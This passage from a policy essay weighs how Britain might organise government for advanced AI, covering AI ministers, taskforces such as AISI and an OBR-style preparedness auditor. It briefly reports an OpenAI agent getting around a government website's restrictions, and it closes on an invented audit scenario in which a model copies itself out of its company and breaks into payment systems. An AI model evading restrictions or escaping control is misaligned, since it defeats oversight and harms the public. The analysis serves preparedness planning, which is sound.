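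Some of the industry's praise for the post therefore goes too far. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* quotes Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing firm Civo, as saying that an AI minister with cabinet authority would have "real leverage to break down cross-Whitehall silos". In cyber defence, however, each department looks after its own systems, and Narayan has no power to make any of them do it better. At a press conference covered in LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines*, he described an OpenAI agent that had got around restrictions on an Australian government website while doing a harmless task, and said it seemed "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain's own cyber defences would be breached.

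A full secretary of state for AI with a department would have more money and staff than a minister without a large one, as well as a legislative programme, but would still have no authority over the health service or the Home Office. Britain had something close to this until July 2026, with Liz Kendall running the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Dunlop thinks abolishing DSIT was a mistake, but concedes that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government. Britain tried a coordinating minister without a large department in 1936, for defence.

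### Canada and the United Arab Emirates

Canada's AI minister has a higher rank than Narayan but much the same problem. Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, as minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation in May 2025. Solomon is a full cabinet member, but he has no AI department and relies on officials in the industry department, which has its own minister. He was given sole charge of only one agency, which promotes economic development in southern Ontario.

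Solomon also inherited no AI law. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems had died in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament, and Solomon said early on that Canada had overemphasized regulation. He signed an agreement with the Canadian AI company Cohere about using its technology in government, and appointed outside advisers to help with a national AI strategy. He had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, but it was delayed into 2026.

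By September 2026 Solomon was spending his time on safety. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reported that he had talked to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", which would evaluate models before their release, and had convened G20 ministers a few days earlier. Carney had suggested modelling the board on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. The new board did not yet exist, but other countries' ministers came to the meetings, and a government without an AI minister might have sent a different person to each one. A single minister probably helps most in diplomacy, because it depends more on contacts and knowledge of the subject than on a budget.

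The United Arab Emirates created the world's first ministerial post for AI in October 2017, when it made Omar Al Olama, then 27, minister of state for artificial intelligence. In 2020 it added the digital economy and remote work to his title. He promoted a national strategy that runs to 2031 and training programmes for officials and programmers. He was still in the job eight years after his appointment.

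The Emirates also became a serious AI power in those years, though most of the credit belongs to people other than the minister. G42, the country's best-known AI company, belongs to a network of businesses chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the council that Abu Dhabi created in 2024 to direct its AI policy and investment. A separate Abu Dhabi research body built Falcon, the country's first well-known language model. Al Olama could explain the policy to the world and train people to carry it out, but members of the ruling family controlled the largest investments.

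### An AI minister in every department

De Minckwitz's plan would put a minister of state for AI in each department, and all of them would sit on his Superintelligence Council. It also called for compulsory training for senior officials and new training programmes for people who want a career in advanced technology, City AM reported.

An AI minister in the health department could ask officials which hospital systems would fail in a cyberattack, press for staff to practise working without them, and tell the Council what the department needed. Working inside the department would give the minister better information than Narayan could get from outside, and a better chance of catching a bad decision while officials were still drafting it, though the health secretary would still control the money.

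The design therefore works best where the secretary of state is willing to prepare for AI but too busy to do it, because a good junior minister can take over the neglected work and do it properly. Where the secretary of state thinks AI preparation is a waste of money, the junior minister can complain to the Council, but most will hesitate to report their own boss to a meeting of other departments.

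### How many ministers the law allows

The government listed 24 ministerial departments before Burnham abolished DSIT. That leaves 23, counting the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet as part of the Cabinet Office. Eight of these are small: the two law officers' departments, the offices of the leaders of the Commons and the Lords, the export credit agency, and the offices for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The other 15 run the main public services or lead on major policy areas. Narayan already covers two of those 15, so the plan needs 13 more ministers to cover the large departments, or 21 more to cover all 23.

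The UK's Ministerial and other Salaries Act 1975 let the government pay up to 109 ministers. The *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Act 2026*, in force since 29 April, raised the limit to 120. The government already had 122 ministers in March, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Salaries (Amendment) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), so the extra salaries mostly went to jobs that had been unpaid. A prime minister can appoint any number of unpaid ministers, but a different law allows only 95 ministers to sit in the House of Commons, to stop a government from filling the chamber with people who have to vote for it. The Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* counted 92 MPs in Burnham's first team.

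| | Legal limit | In post | With 13 more | With 21 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers who can draw a salary | 120 | 122 (March 2026) | 135 | 143 |
| Ministers who are MPs | 95 | 92 (July 2026) | 105 | 113 |

The second row assumes that all the new ministers are MPs. To stay within the law, Burnham could appoint only three from the Commons and would have to find ten or more in the Lords. Some might be very good. Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, came into government as a peer. But MPs could not question ministers from the Lords in the Commons chamber, and at least 15 ministers across the government would be unpaid.

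The law also limits ministerial salaries by rank. It now allows 54 for secretaries of state and ministers of state together, of which up to 22 can go to the top rank. If a prime minister uses all 22, 32 are left for ministers of state, and 13 new AI ministers would take two-fifths of them. The posts would not be expensive. At the salaries that ministers of state claimed in March 2026, £31,680 for an MP and £81,485 for a peer, 13 would cost between £0.4 million and £1.1 million a year, before pensions and staff. The obstacle is the limited number of posts, which the ministers who hold them will defend.

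Most departments would therefore have to add AI to an existing minister's job. The prisons minister, for example, would become the prisons and AI minister. The post would still have the rank and title the plan calls for, but escapes, overcrowding and Commons business might take up most of the minister's week, leaving much less attention for AI than the plan intends.

Departments could instead give the work to officials, as the United States did. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to name chief AI officers, and many agencies chose their existing chief information or data officer. Using officials avoids any limit on the number of ministers. It also makes it easier to see when one person is dividing their time between two jobs, because the agency has to name the person. Officials can't argue with a cabinet minister on equal terms, though ministers of state can't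 quite do so either.

### The green ministers

Britain tried a very similar design for the environment. In September 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government published a white paper, *This Common Inheritance*, that asked each department to name a "green minister" to consider how its policies and spending affected the environment. Most of these ministers were junior and nearly all had another job. In 1991 the government issued guidance on how officials should appraise a policy's environmental effects before ministers decided on it.

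The ministers had no budgets of their own and no veto. In the early years they met infrequently and in private. Andrew Jordan, a political scientist who has studied the system for decades, called his 2002 account of it *Efficient Hardware and Light Green Software*. Britain had an impressive collection of committees, ministers and procedures by European standards (the hardware), but the political commitment to use them (the software) was weak. Departments continued to treat the environment as mainly the environment department's business.

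Duncan Russel and Jordan later examined the environmental appraisals and found that officials often skipped them, or did them too late to do much except justify a decision already made. One would expect this if the green minister depends on the department that wants the policy. A junior transport minister who asked for an honest appraisal of a new motorway was asking officials for evidence against their own secretary of state.

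Tony Blair's government tried to strengthen the system after 1997. Michael Meacher, the environment minister, chaired the green ministers, who published annual reports from 1999 and became a cabinet subcommittee in 2001. Parliament also set up the Environmental Audit Committee, a group of MPs who checked what departments had done.

The MPs found that the green ministers had been most active in what Whitehall called green housekeeping, which meant saving energy and water, recycling, and buying greener supplies for the government's own buildings. They found much less effect on policy. For example, the Committee complained that nobody had systematically appraised the environmental effects of the 1998 spending review, which set departments' budgets for three years.

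They did not always manage their departments' own operations well either. In 2000 ministers committed departments to buying timber from legal and sustainable sources. Two years later Greenpeace found contractors using African tropical hardwood to refurbish the Cabinet Office, and the Committee reported that it had seen no evidence that departments had significantly changed what they bought.

AI ministers would probably drift towards easy projects too. Their equivalent of recycling is software that drafts letters or summarises case files, which saves money, gives the minister something to announce, and upsets few colleagues. Finding out whether the department could pay pensions by hand if its AI tools failed is slow and expensive, and embarrassing if it can't. Departments want what AI offers, so they would welcome these ministers more warmly than they welcomed the green ones, but mainly for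 help with adoption. A minister who spends four days a week promoting AI tools may not be the best person to plan for those tools failing.

Greening government is also a harder test in one respect, because environmental damage often falls on people outside the department that causes it, so the department loses little by ignoring its green minister. An AI-assisted cyberattack can take down the department's own services, as happened to the work and pensions department in November 2026. After an attack like that, a secretary of state has good reasons to listen to an AI minister. Job losses and the misuse of AI in biology are more like pollution, because the department best able to prevent the harm may not be the one that suffers it.

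### How quickly ministers move on

Ministers need time to learn a technical subject, and British ministers rarely get much. Camrose spent 16 months as AI minister, Clark 14, and Narayan 10 before his promotion. Narayan's move was better than most reshuffles because it kept his knowledge in government. Turnover has been especially high in housing, where Conservative-led governments had about 16 ministers in the 14 years to 2024.

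Many ministers can also change at once. The Institute for Government found that by the end of Burnham's first week, 82 ministers had started new roles, about two-thirds of a government of the usual size, and 24 of them had never been ministers before. In 11 departments, at least half of the junior ministers were new to their department. Burnham replaced all eight ministers in the Cabinet Office. The work and pensions department kept six of its seven, so most of its ministers already knew how it worked when attackers hit it four months later.

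A good prime minister can protect a single AI minister from turnover, but protecting a whole council would be much harder. If 15 departmental AI ministers each stayed for two years, which would be long by the standard of Britain's AI posts so far, the council would lose seven or eight members a year. About five complete sets of ministers would serve during its ten-year plan. Most of them would leave before anyone could tell that a target had slipped, so they would never have to explain why.

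### Rank, training and a shared council

De Minckwitz's plan partly addresses these problems by proposing ministers of state, whereas many green ministers held the lowest rank. A minister of state gets better briefing and is harder for officials to ignore. But the higher rank does little in the most important argument, the one with the secretary of state, and a few green ministers held that rank anyway.

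Training senior officials is a better answer. Green ministers had guidance documents, but most of the officials around them had no particular knowledge of the environment and no reason to learn about it. If every senior official had to learn what AI systems can do and how they fail, a new minister would be joining officials who already understood the problem. Officials also change jobs often, but the government keeps the benefit of the training when an official moves from, say, health to transport. Large organisations are good at making people complete courses, but it is unclear how much officials would learn from a compulsory one.

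A shared council would let the ministers compare their preparations, and a department with no plan for losing its computers would look bad beside one that had practised for it. But the green ministers also had a committee, and ten years of meetings gave them little influence over spending. In de Minckwitz's design, an outside office would audit readiness from the beginning, which is probably the important difference. The green ministers worked for seven years before MPs began auditing them, and by then departments had learned that they could neglect the job without much consequence.

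Burnham could try a smaller version well within the legal limits. He could give the AI job to an existing minister of state in each of the four or five departments whose services people would miss first in a crisis, and move enough of that minister's other work to colleagues to leave two clear days a week. He could also require those ministers to see any large AI purchase before the secretary of state approves it, and ask any secretary of state who overrules their AI minister to explain why in writing to the AI Cabinet Committee.

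## A taskforce with its own budget and powers

Supporters of a taskforce want a small team at the centre of government with its own money, a head from outside the civil service, and permission to skip some of the usual approvals. Committees and ministers mostly help departments agree on what to do, and supporters think that doing it is harder. For example, if an AI minister gets officials to admit that they could not pay benefits for long without their usual computers, someone still has to design a backup, hire engineers, sign contracts and test the result.

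### The Tony Blair Institute's proposals

The Tony Blair Institute published the best-known plan of this kind, *A New National Purpose*, in June 2023, two years before William Hague wrote the foreword to de Minckwitz's plan. Blair and Hague (2023) argued that AI moved faster than government decisions, and that most of the people who understood it worked for a few companies.

They wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council and get more advice from those companies. They complained that official advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was headline news. The Council's advice on language models fits this criticism, since it came the month after ChatGPT was released.

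Blair and Hague also wanted to strengthen the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced that April with £100 million in funding. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The taskforce's head would report directly to the prime minister. It would recruit its own team and borrow experts from AI companies for a year at a time. It would also be exempt from the Treasury's usual tests, which are based on what a project will deliver, something nobody can honestly predict for research. The taskforce would first look for problems worth solving, then ask the prime minister to approve a few of them as missions.

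The most ambitious proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel. It would test advanced models, keep the government's knowledge close to the frontier, and fund safer kinds of AI that companies were neglecting. Companies would give it details of their models, at first voluntarily and perhaps later by law, and within five years it would become the core of an international regulator. Blair and Hague thought it would be better not to fund the laboratory at all than to give it too little to matter globally. For comparison, they put DeepMind's budget before its merger with Google's other AI team at about £1 billion a year.

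### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to AISI

Some of this happened quickly, though not only because of Blair and Hague. The AI Council met for the last time eight days after they published, but its members' terms were ending anyway. Five days after they published, the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. He reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary.

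Hogarth later said that when he arrived, the department employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. He recruited others from companies and universities, and in September 2023 the team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, when the taskforce was a little over six months old, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Keir Starmer's government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

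The taskforce's job had become much narrower by then. The government had originally also wanted it to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the British AI industry. Those tasks stayed with the technology department, while the new institute focused on testing models and studying their risks.

AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money by 2026, The Indian Express reported. HM Treasury added £120 million in the autumn (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The total, £480 million, is about half of what DeepMind used to spend in a year.

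AISI is too small by Blair and Hague's standard, but it has done well, since testing models evidently costs much less than building them. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

The rest of Sentinel did not follow. AISI is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over a model. More money would not have solved its worst problem, which was losing access to models. According to Coleman and Lawrence in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, Donald Trump put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, which cut off British users, including AISI, for three weeks.

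### The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham launched a second AI taskforce on 24 July 2026, four days after taking office. It sits in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, alongside 10 Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The UK government announced that its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity across the country".

It is not obvious who is in charge of the taskforce. Patrick Vallance chairs it, but according to the same announcement, Kanishka Narayan leads it. In August the government appointed Ollie Ilott, AISI's founding director, as the senior official who runs it (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). This may work well if the three get on, but a company with urgent news about a model would still have to guess which of them to call.

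The UK government's *machinery of government changes fact sheet* said that a prime ministerial adviser on AI would also support the taskforce. Jade Leung left that post at the end of September for personal reasons, along with her full-time job at AISI. She became the taskforce's security adviser and AISI's vice-chair, and the government promised to appoint a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

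Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few details about the remit at the launch. By early December the taskforce appeared to have published no strategy, budget or headcount. The autumn funding package, worth more than £600 million, included money for AISI, a biosecurity laboratory, cyber defences and British AI companies, but listed none for the taskforce.

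People outside the taskforce also seem to be doing the security work. On 12 October Narayan announced that he, the security minister and the cyber minister would lead an urgent effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. He asked the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI to work out how to contain AI agents that go wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Later that month the Council for Science and Technology, which advises ministers, asked for a single government lead on AI sovereignty, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). The advisers probably did not think the taskforce already filled that role.

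The taskforce may still be active, because a team in the prime minister's office may do most of its work through others. But it looks more like a coordinating unit than the independent operator Blair and Hague had in mind. In September Burnham's office set up three more taskforces, on the cost of living, public control of essential services, and community renewal. Their job is to "coordinate departments and ministers", according to the Cabinet Office's *Prime Minister puts public control, community regeneration and cost-of-living at the heart* (2026).

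The armed forces have a stronger version, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which Starmer launched in June 2026. It reports to the head of the armed forces and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It started with a few specific problems, such as processing intelligence data faster, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Such exemptions are easier to grant inside one department, where a single secretary of state is responsible for the results. But Burnham can ask a sympathetic chancellor for similar ones, because John Healey, who now holds that post, set up the military taskforce with Starmer when he was defence secretary.

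### Powers of direction, protected money and failed bets

Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, want Burnham's taskforce to have much more power. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published their piece without necessarily endorsing it. They argue that the taskforce's only mission should be to secure Britain's long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this Parliament.

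The proposed taskforce would have powers of direction, meaning it could tell departments that hold up British AI what to do. The main targets are the energy and housing departments, which deal with electricity and planning. The proposal cites an estimate by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in America, mostly because connecting it to the grid takes ten months longer. The taskforce could, for example, move data centres into the faster planning system for nationally significant projects, or write its aims into the policy statement that guides the energy regulator.

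Those powers belong by law to secretaries of state, and Parliament has to approve the energy statement. A taskforce could not use them itself without a new Act, so in practice its power of direction would be Burnham telling a secretary of state to cooperate. That could be very effective, but only while Burnham remained interested and in office.

Coleman and Lawrence also want a ring-fenced budget, which the Treasury sets aside for one purpose and nobody can divert when another programme overspends. Ministers would approve the taskforce's spending quickly and accept that some projects would fail. This is hard for officials, because auditors and MPs can easily see the money lost on a failed project but rarely notice the benefits missed when a project is never tried.

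One proposed bet is to offer American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in return for guaranteed access to their best models. If Washington restricted access again, the companies would have contracts and expensive buildings in Britain, so they would lobby against the restriction. This seems optimistic, because a contract with the British government would not release a company from American law. When Trump imposed the controls in June, Anthropic complied by withdrawing the models from all its users, including Americans.

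The proposed fallback is better. Britain would control enough computing capacity to keep its most important public services running if it lost access to foreign models, using openly available models instead. The taskforce would publish a target within six months. A department could test its preparation by switching off the foreign model for a day and checking whether its services still worked.

### How the Vaccine Taskforce worked

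Blair and Hague, Coleman and Lawrence, and Burnham's government all invoke the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. Starmer's government did too in January 2025, when it promised a team with "the agility of the Vaccines Task Force" to support British AI companies, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025).

The announcement of Burnham's taskforce misleadingly described Vallance as "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce". Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, pressed for the Vaccine Taskforce and helped to set it up in April 2020, but Kate Bingham chaired it from May to December that year. Bingham was a venture capitalist who had spent decades investing in drug companies. Boris Johnson appointed her without an open competition, and her husband was a Treasury minister, which led to complaints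 of favouritism.

Bingham reported directly to Johnson, while her team worked inside the business department. The team combined civil servants with people who had developed, manufactured and bought medicines. They judged which vaccines might work and could be made in large quantities, then negotiated with the companies. A small panel of ministers, including one from the Treasury, approved the deals, often within days. A normal purchase of that size could have spent months passing between departments.

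The government had to place orders before anyone knew which vaccines worked, so the team ordered seven candidates of four types, chosen from more than 200 in development. If each had a one-in-four chance of success and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all seven failing would be 0.75⁷, or about 13%, leaving an 87% chance that at least one would work. In reality, the risks were partly related because most of the candidates targeted the same protein on the virus, but choosing different types reduced the danger that one flaw would make them all fail.

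The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, examined the programme in December 2020. The government had signed contracts for five vaccines, covering up to 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had provisional agreements for two more, bringing the total to 357 million doses, more than five for every person in Britain. The government had to pay about £0.9 billion of the £2.9 billion up front, and would not get it back if a vaccine failed. The auditors put the likely cost of the whole effort, including giving the vaccines in England, at up to £11.7 billion.

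On 8 December 2020 Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer vaccine outside a trial. That vaccine and those from AstraZeneca and Moderna accounted for nearly all of the main vaccination campaign. The government cancelled its contract with Valneva the next year, and the other three vaccines arrived too late to matter much or went unused in Britain. They were still sensible purchases, because the pandemic had cut national output by roughly a tenth, or about £200 billion over a year, and even the full £2.9 billion was less than the output lost in a week.

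The taskforce's main goal was easy to measure by counting doses. Officially, it also had to help other countries get vaccines and prepare Britain for future pandemics, but everyone knew these goals were secondary.

| | Vaccine Taskforce (2020) | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) | Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Kate Bingham, venture capitalist | Ian Hogarth, technology investor | Patrick Vallance, former chief scientific adviser |
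| Chair reported to | Prime minister | Prime minister and technology secretary | Prime minister |
| Main job | Buy vaccines that work | Study the risks of frontier AI | Carry out the AI strategy and spread the use of AI |
| Money | £2.9 billion in contracts by December 2020 | £100 million | None announced |

Four months after its launch, the Vaccine Taskforce had agreements covering six vaccines. Burnham's taskforce had been running slightly longer than that when attackers hit the work and pensions department, and it had no comparable achievement.

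### What carries over to AI

The comparison is a little unfair, because no single purchase would prepare Britain for advanced AI. Blair and Hague saw this in 2023, so they wanted a first phase for finding problems. They also thought an AI taskforce would have to work with many more departments than Bingham's team, which dealt mostly with companies and laboratories.

Coleman and Lawrence disagree on that last point and credit the Vaccine Taskforce with using policy tools across several departments. The taskforce did need help from the health service and the medicines regulator, but both badly wanted a vaccine too, so Bingham had no need to give them orders. An energy department that has promised its next grid connection to a factory has much less reason to help an AI taskforce.

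AI preparations also differ from Bingham's vaccine portfolio because they usually can't replace one another. Any one good vaccine would have been enough, so seven risky bets added up to a fairly safe plan. But a backup for the pensions system does nothing about an engineered virus, and a biology laboratory can't help people who lose their jobs. If Britain needed seven different preparations to work, and each had a 75% chance, the chance of all seven working would be only 13%. A taskforce can still place several bets on each problem, but it needs a separate set for each.

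Parts of the job resemble buying vaccines. The autumn package included £65 million to monitor biological threats and develop medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, and a team like Bingham's would be well suited to spending it. Some cyber defence goals are nearly as easy to measure as vaccine doses. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Narayan as saying that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. But the government did that through an existing service, without a new taskforce.

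The goals of Burnham's taskforce also make it a poor fit for this comparison. Its stated aims are mostly about growth and public services, and Vallance took on a second job the same day, as chair of a scheme to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge. Growth helps pay for preparations, and officials who use AI may understand its risks better, but the taskforce will face the same temptation as departmental AI ministers to hand out new software and put off planning for its failure. Coleman and Lawrence share this worry, and say a taskforce that only gets Whitehall to use AI "a little more" will have failed.

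Growth and safety can also conflict directly. The taskforce might be trying to persuade a company to build a data centre in Wales in the same week that AISI, now part of the same office, finds a dangerous flaw in the company's newest model. The taskforce would then have a reason to want a short delay in publishing the finding, and AISI's freedom to publish it would depend on its independence. The Frontier AI Taskforce avoided much of this conflict by giving up its growth work when it became an institute.

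### Keeping the staff and the knowledge

Temporary teams attract people who would never join the civil service permanently. Bingham agreed to serve for about six months and left at the end of 2020, and others soon went back to industry. In 2022 the government split what remained of the Vaccine Taskforce between the health security agency and an office for the life sciences.

The taskforce's long-term work did badly. The government had put more than £200 million into a national centre for making vaccines near Oxford, partly to prepare for the next pandemic. It sold the unfinished centre in 2022 to an American company, which later stopped work on it. Bingham complained to MPs that much of the expertise her team had built up was gone. Wartime production ministries faced a similar problem when the fighting stopped, but their emergency was over, whereas AI would probably still be advancing when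 a temporary taskforce closed.

Defenders of taskforces can point to AISI, which began as a temporary team and has continued under three prime ministers from two parties, through a change of name and a move to a new department. Its budget has grown, and it still employs leading researchers, partly because it has been able to advertise technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. A taskforce can hire quickly while ministers are paying attention, then become an established institution once it has proved useful.

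Even AISI has trouble keeping its leaders. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that in autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had led AI work at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director and said he wanted AISI to become a "lasting authority". By November 2026 it had two new directors and had lost Leung as its full-time chief technology officer. Ilott's move to Burnham's taskforce takes his experience to the centre of government, but few people in Britain can do these jobs, so a new taskforce may well hire from the last one.

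AISI has also lasted as a different kind of body from the one these proposals describe, because it has no authority to direct departments or to buy what they need in a crisis. Its survival is good evidence that a taskforce can leave expertise behind, but much weaker evidence that one could keep emergency spending powers, which the Treasury has strong reasons to take back once the pressure eases.

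In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) used an even older example, the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The example supports his case for institutions with expertise. The law also let those inspectors enter a mill without the owner's consent, a power AISI lacks.

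## An independent office that audits preparedness

Supporters of an independent office for AI think it should check whether government departments could cope with an AI crisis, and publish its findings even when ministers would rather keep them quiet. It would inspect the government much as the factory inspectors of 1833 inspected mill owners.

Ministers sometimes withhold findings that the country is poorly prepared. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic with about 950 participants. The organisers concluded that the country's preparations were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and ministers did not publish their report. A newspaper obtained a copy in May 2020, when Covid had already killed tens of thousands of people in Britain, and the government released it that October. If the report had been published earlier, MPs could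 have asked every year which weaknesses remained, though this might not have saved anyone.

### The Office for Superintelligence

In de Minckwitz's plan, the Office for Superintelligence would advise public bodies and audit the government's preparedness. City AM reported that it is modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes independent forecasts of Britain's economy and public finances.

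A hospital might ask the Office whether an AI system could safely read scans without a radiologist. The Office might then ask the health department what hospitals would do if that system stopped working. Advising and auditing are both useful, but they can conflict. If the Office had recommended a backup system that later failed, its auditors would have to criticise their colleagues' advice.

The OBR, the model for the Office for Superintelligence, doesn't have this problem because the law bars it from considering alternative policies, so it never recommends any. The Office for Superintelligence could reduce its conflict by publishing general standards, such as how often to test a backup, and refusing to advise on particular purchases.

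### How the OBR works

Before 2010 chancellors had the final say over the Treasury's forecasts. A chancellor who wanted to spend more could assume faster growth, which made future borrowing look smaller. George Osborne set up the OBR within a week of becoming chancellor in May 2010, and Parliament gave it a legal basis the next year in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act.

A chair and two other experts are responsible for the forecasts. The chancellor chooses them, but the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs from several parties, can veto their appointment or dismissal. The OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, and can make officials explain it. If the Treasury thinks a tax cut will cost £2 billion, the OBR can see the calculation and question the people who did it.

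The OBR must publish at least two forecasts a year and regular reports on longer-term risks to the public finances. It also judges whether the government is likely to meet its own borrowing rules. The chancellor may disagree with a forecast but must explain why to Parliament, and the Treasury must reply formally to the OBR's report on fiscal risks. These duties to respond come from a charter that the Treasury writes and MPs approve.

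In September 2022 Liz Truss's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered him a draft. The government's borrowing costs jumped, and Truss and Kwarteng both lost their jobs within weeks. Parliament changed the law in 2024 so that the OBR can produce a forecast on its own initiative if a chancellor announces very large measures without one.

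Much of the punishment Truss faced came from investors. An AI office would not have their help, because lenders are unlikely to charge the government more for borrowing when a department fails an audit of its backup systems.

### Evidence on fiscal councils

About 50 bodies around the world, which economists call fiscal councils, do work similar to the OBR's. They are meant to counter over-optimism in official budget forecasts. In a 2011 paper, Jeffrey Frankel, an economist at Harvard, compared these forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy the size of Britain's, an error of 1.5% would be about £45 billion a year. Chile, which leaves key assumptions such as the long-run copper price to independent experts, did not show the same bias.

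In 2013 Frankel and Jesse Schreger studied the eurozone, where governments are supposed to keep deficits below 3% of GDP. Governments over the limit tended to forecast rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body provided the budget forecasts.

Design details seem to matter a lot. An International Monetary Fund study the same year found no clear link between merely having a fiscal council and healthier public finances. Councils did better when they had legal independence, a role in forecasting and a strong media presence. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues found in 2019 that countries with independent councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts.

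None of these studies is an experiment. Countries that set up strong watchdogs may already have been more careful with money, and that earlier caution probably explains some of the apparent benefit. The studies are also mostly about forecasts, which a government can correct immediately by accepting someone else's numbers. Correcting a gap in preparedness takes longer, because a department that accepts an audit's findings still has to build the backup system it lacks.

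Independent experts can also be wrong. The OBR spent years expecting productivity growth to recover from the financial crisis, and repeatedly cut its forecasts when it didn't. The most recent cut, in November 2025, was from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Auditors would have less reason than ministers to be optimistic about preparations for AI, but they could still misjudge what AI will be able to do.

Legal protection has its limits too. Hungary's fiscal council started work in 2009 under its own law. In 2010 it criticised the first budget of Viktor Orbán's new government, and his parliamentary majority promptly removed its staff and most of its money.

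### The OBR's recent troubles

On 26 November 2025 journalists found the OBR's Budget documents online about 40 minutes before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her speech. The OBR had put them at a web address that was easy to guess. The OBR's investigation called this the worst failure in its history, and the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The Treasury Committee (2025) had expected to question him the next morning.

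The OBR released its spring 2026 forecast through the Treasury because its own new arrangements were not ready. At a hearing transcribed by UK Parliament, Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, stressed that the Treasury did not interfere, and Robert Chote, Hughes's predecessor, said the rationale for the OBR was "as robust now as it was" when the office was created.

Replacing Hughes was slow. In another transcript from UK Parliament, MPs raised the vacancy with the Treasury minister Torsten Bell. He said the OBR was operating fully within the law with two members, but the Labour MP John Grady read him the passage of the Act that sets out who the office "is" to consist of. Those two members were still the only witnesses from the OBR's forecasting leadership at a hearing on 19 May for the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026). There is no sign that the government delayed deliberately. But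 a government that wanted less scrutiny could leave the top job empty, since MPs can only veto a candidate after the chancellor has nominated one.

In the same week as the leak, the OBR also showed why its independence is useful. On 28 November 2025 it published the forecasts it had privately given the Treasury before the Budget. By 31 October, these showed Reeves meeting her main borrowing rule with £4.2 billion to spare. Four days later, she gave a speech that dwelt on weak productivity and prepared the public for tax rises. Her opponents accused her of misleading people, which she denied. Publishing the forecasts let the public compare her speech with what the OBR had told the Treasury.

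A similar leak would do more damage at an AI office. Traders saw the Budget less than an hour early, but a list of government payment systems without a working backup would help an attacker for months. The OBR has only about 50 staff and evidently struggled to run a secure website. An office with much more sensitive files would need to spend more on protecting them.

### An audit from start to finish

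Mengesha and colleagues provide a method for working out what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. They leave it to later work to assess whether any particular government can do these things, and an independent office could make that assessment. The example below uses a crisis they mention briefly, but the timeline, findings and scores are invented.

**Choosing a scenario.** Mengesha and colleagues sort scenarios by yes-or-no features, because auditors who picked the scenarios that worried them most would probably pick several versions of the same one. American emergency planners once drew up 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities they produced leaned heavily towards terrorism. For loss of control over AI, the features are whether only a few people have access to the system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive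 self-improvement has taken place. Mengesha and colleagues look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.

Suppose the office selects a case in which an unreleased model copies itself out of an AI company's computers and runs on rented cloud servers. The auditors write a timeline. On the first day, the company's engineers notice strange network traffic. By the third day, copies are on servers in several countries, including Britain. By the sixth day, the copies are breaking into payment systems to get money for more servers.

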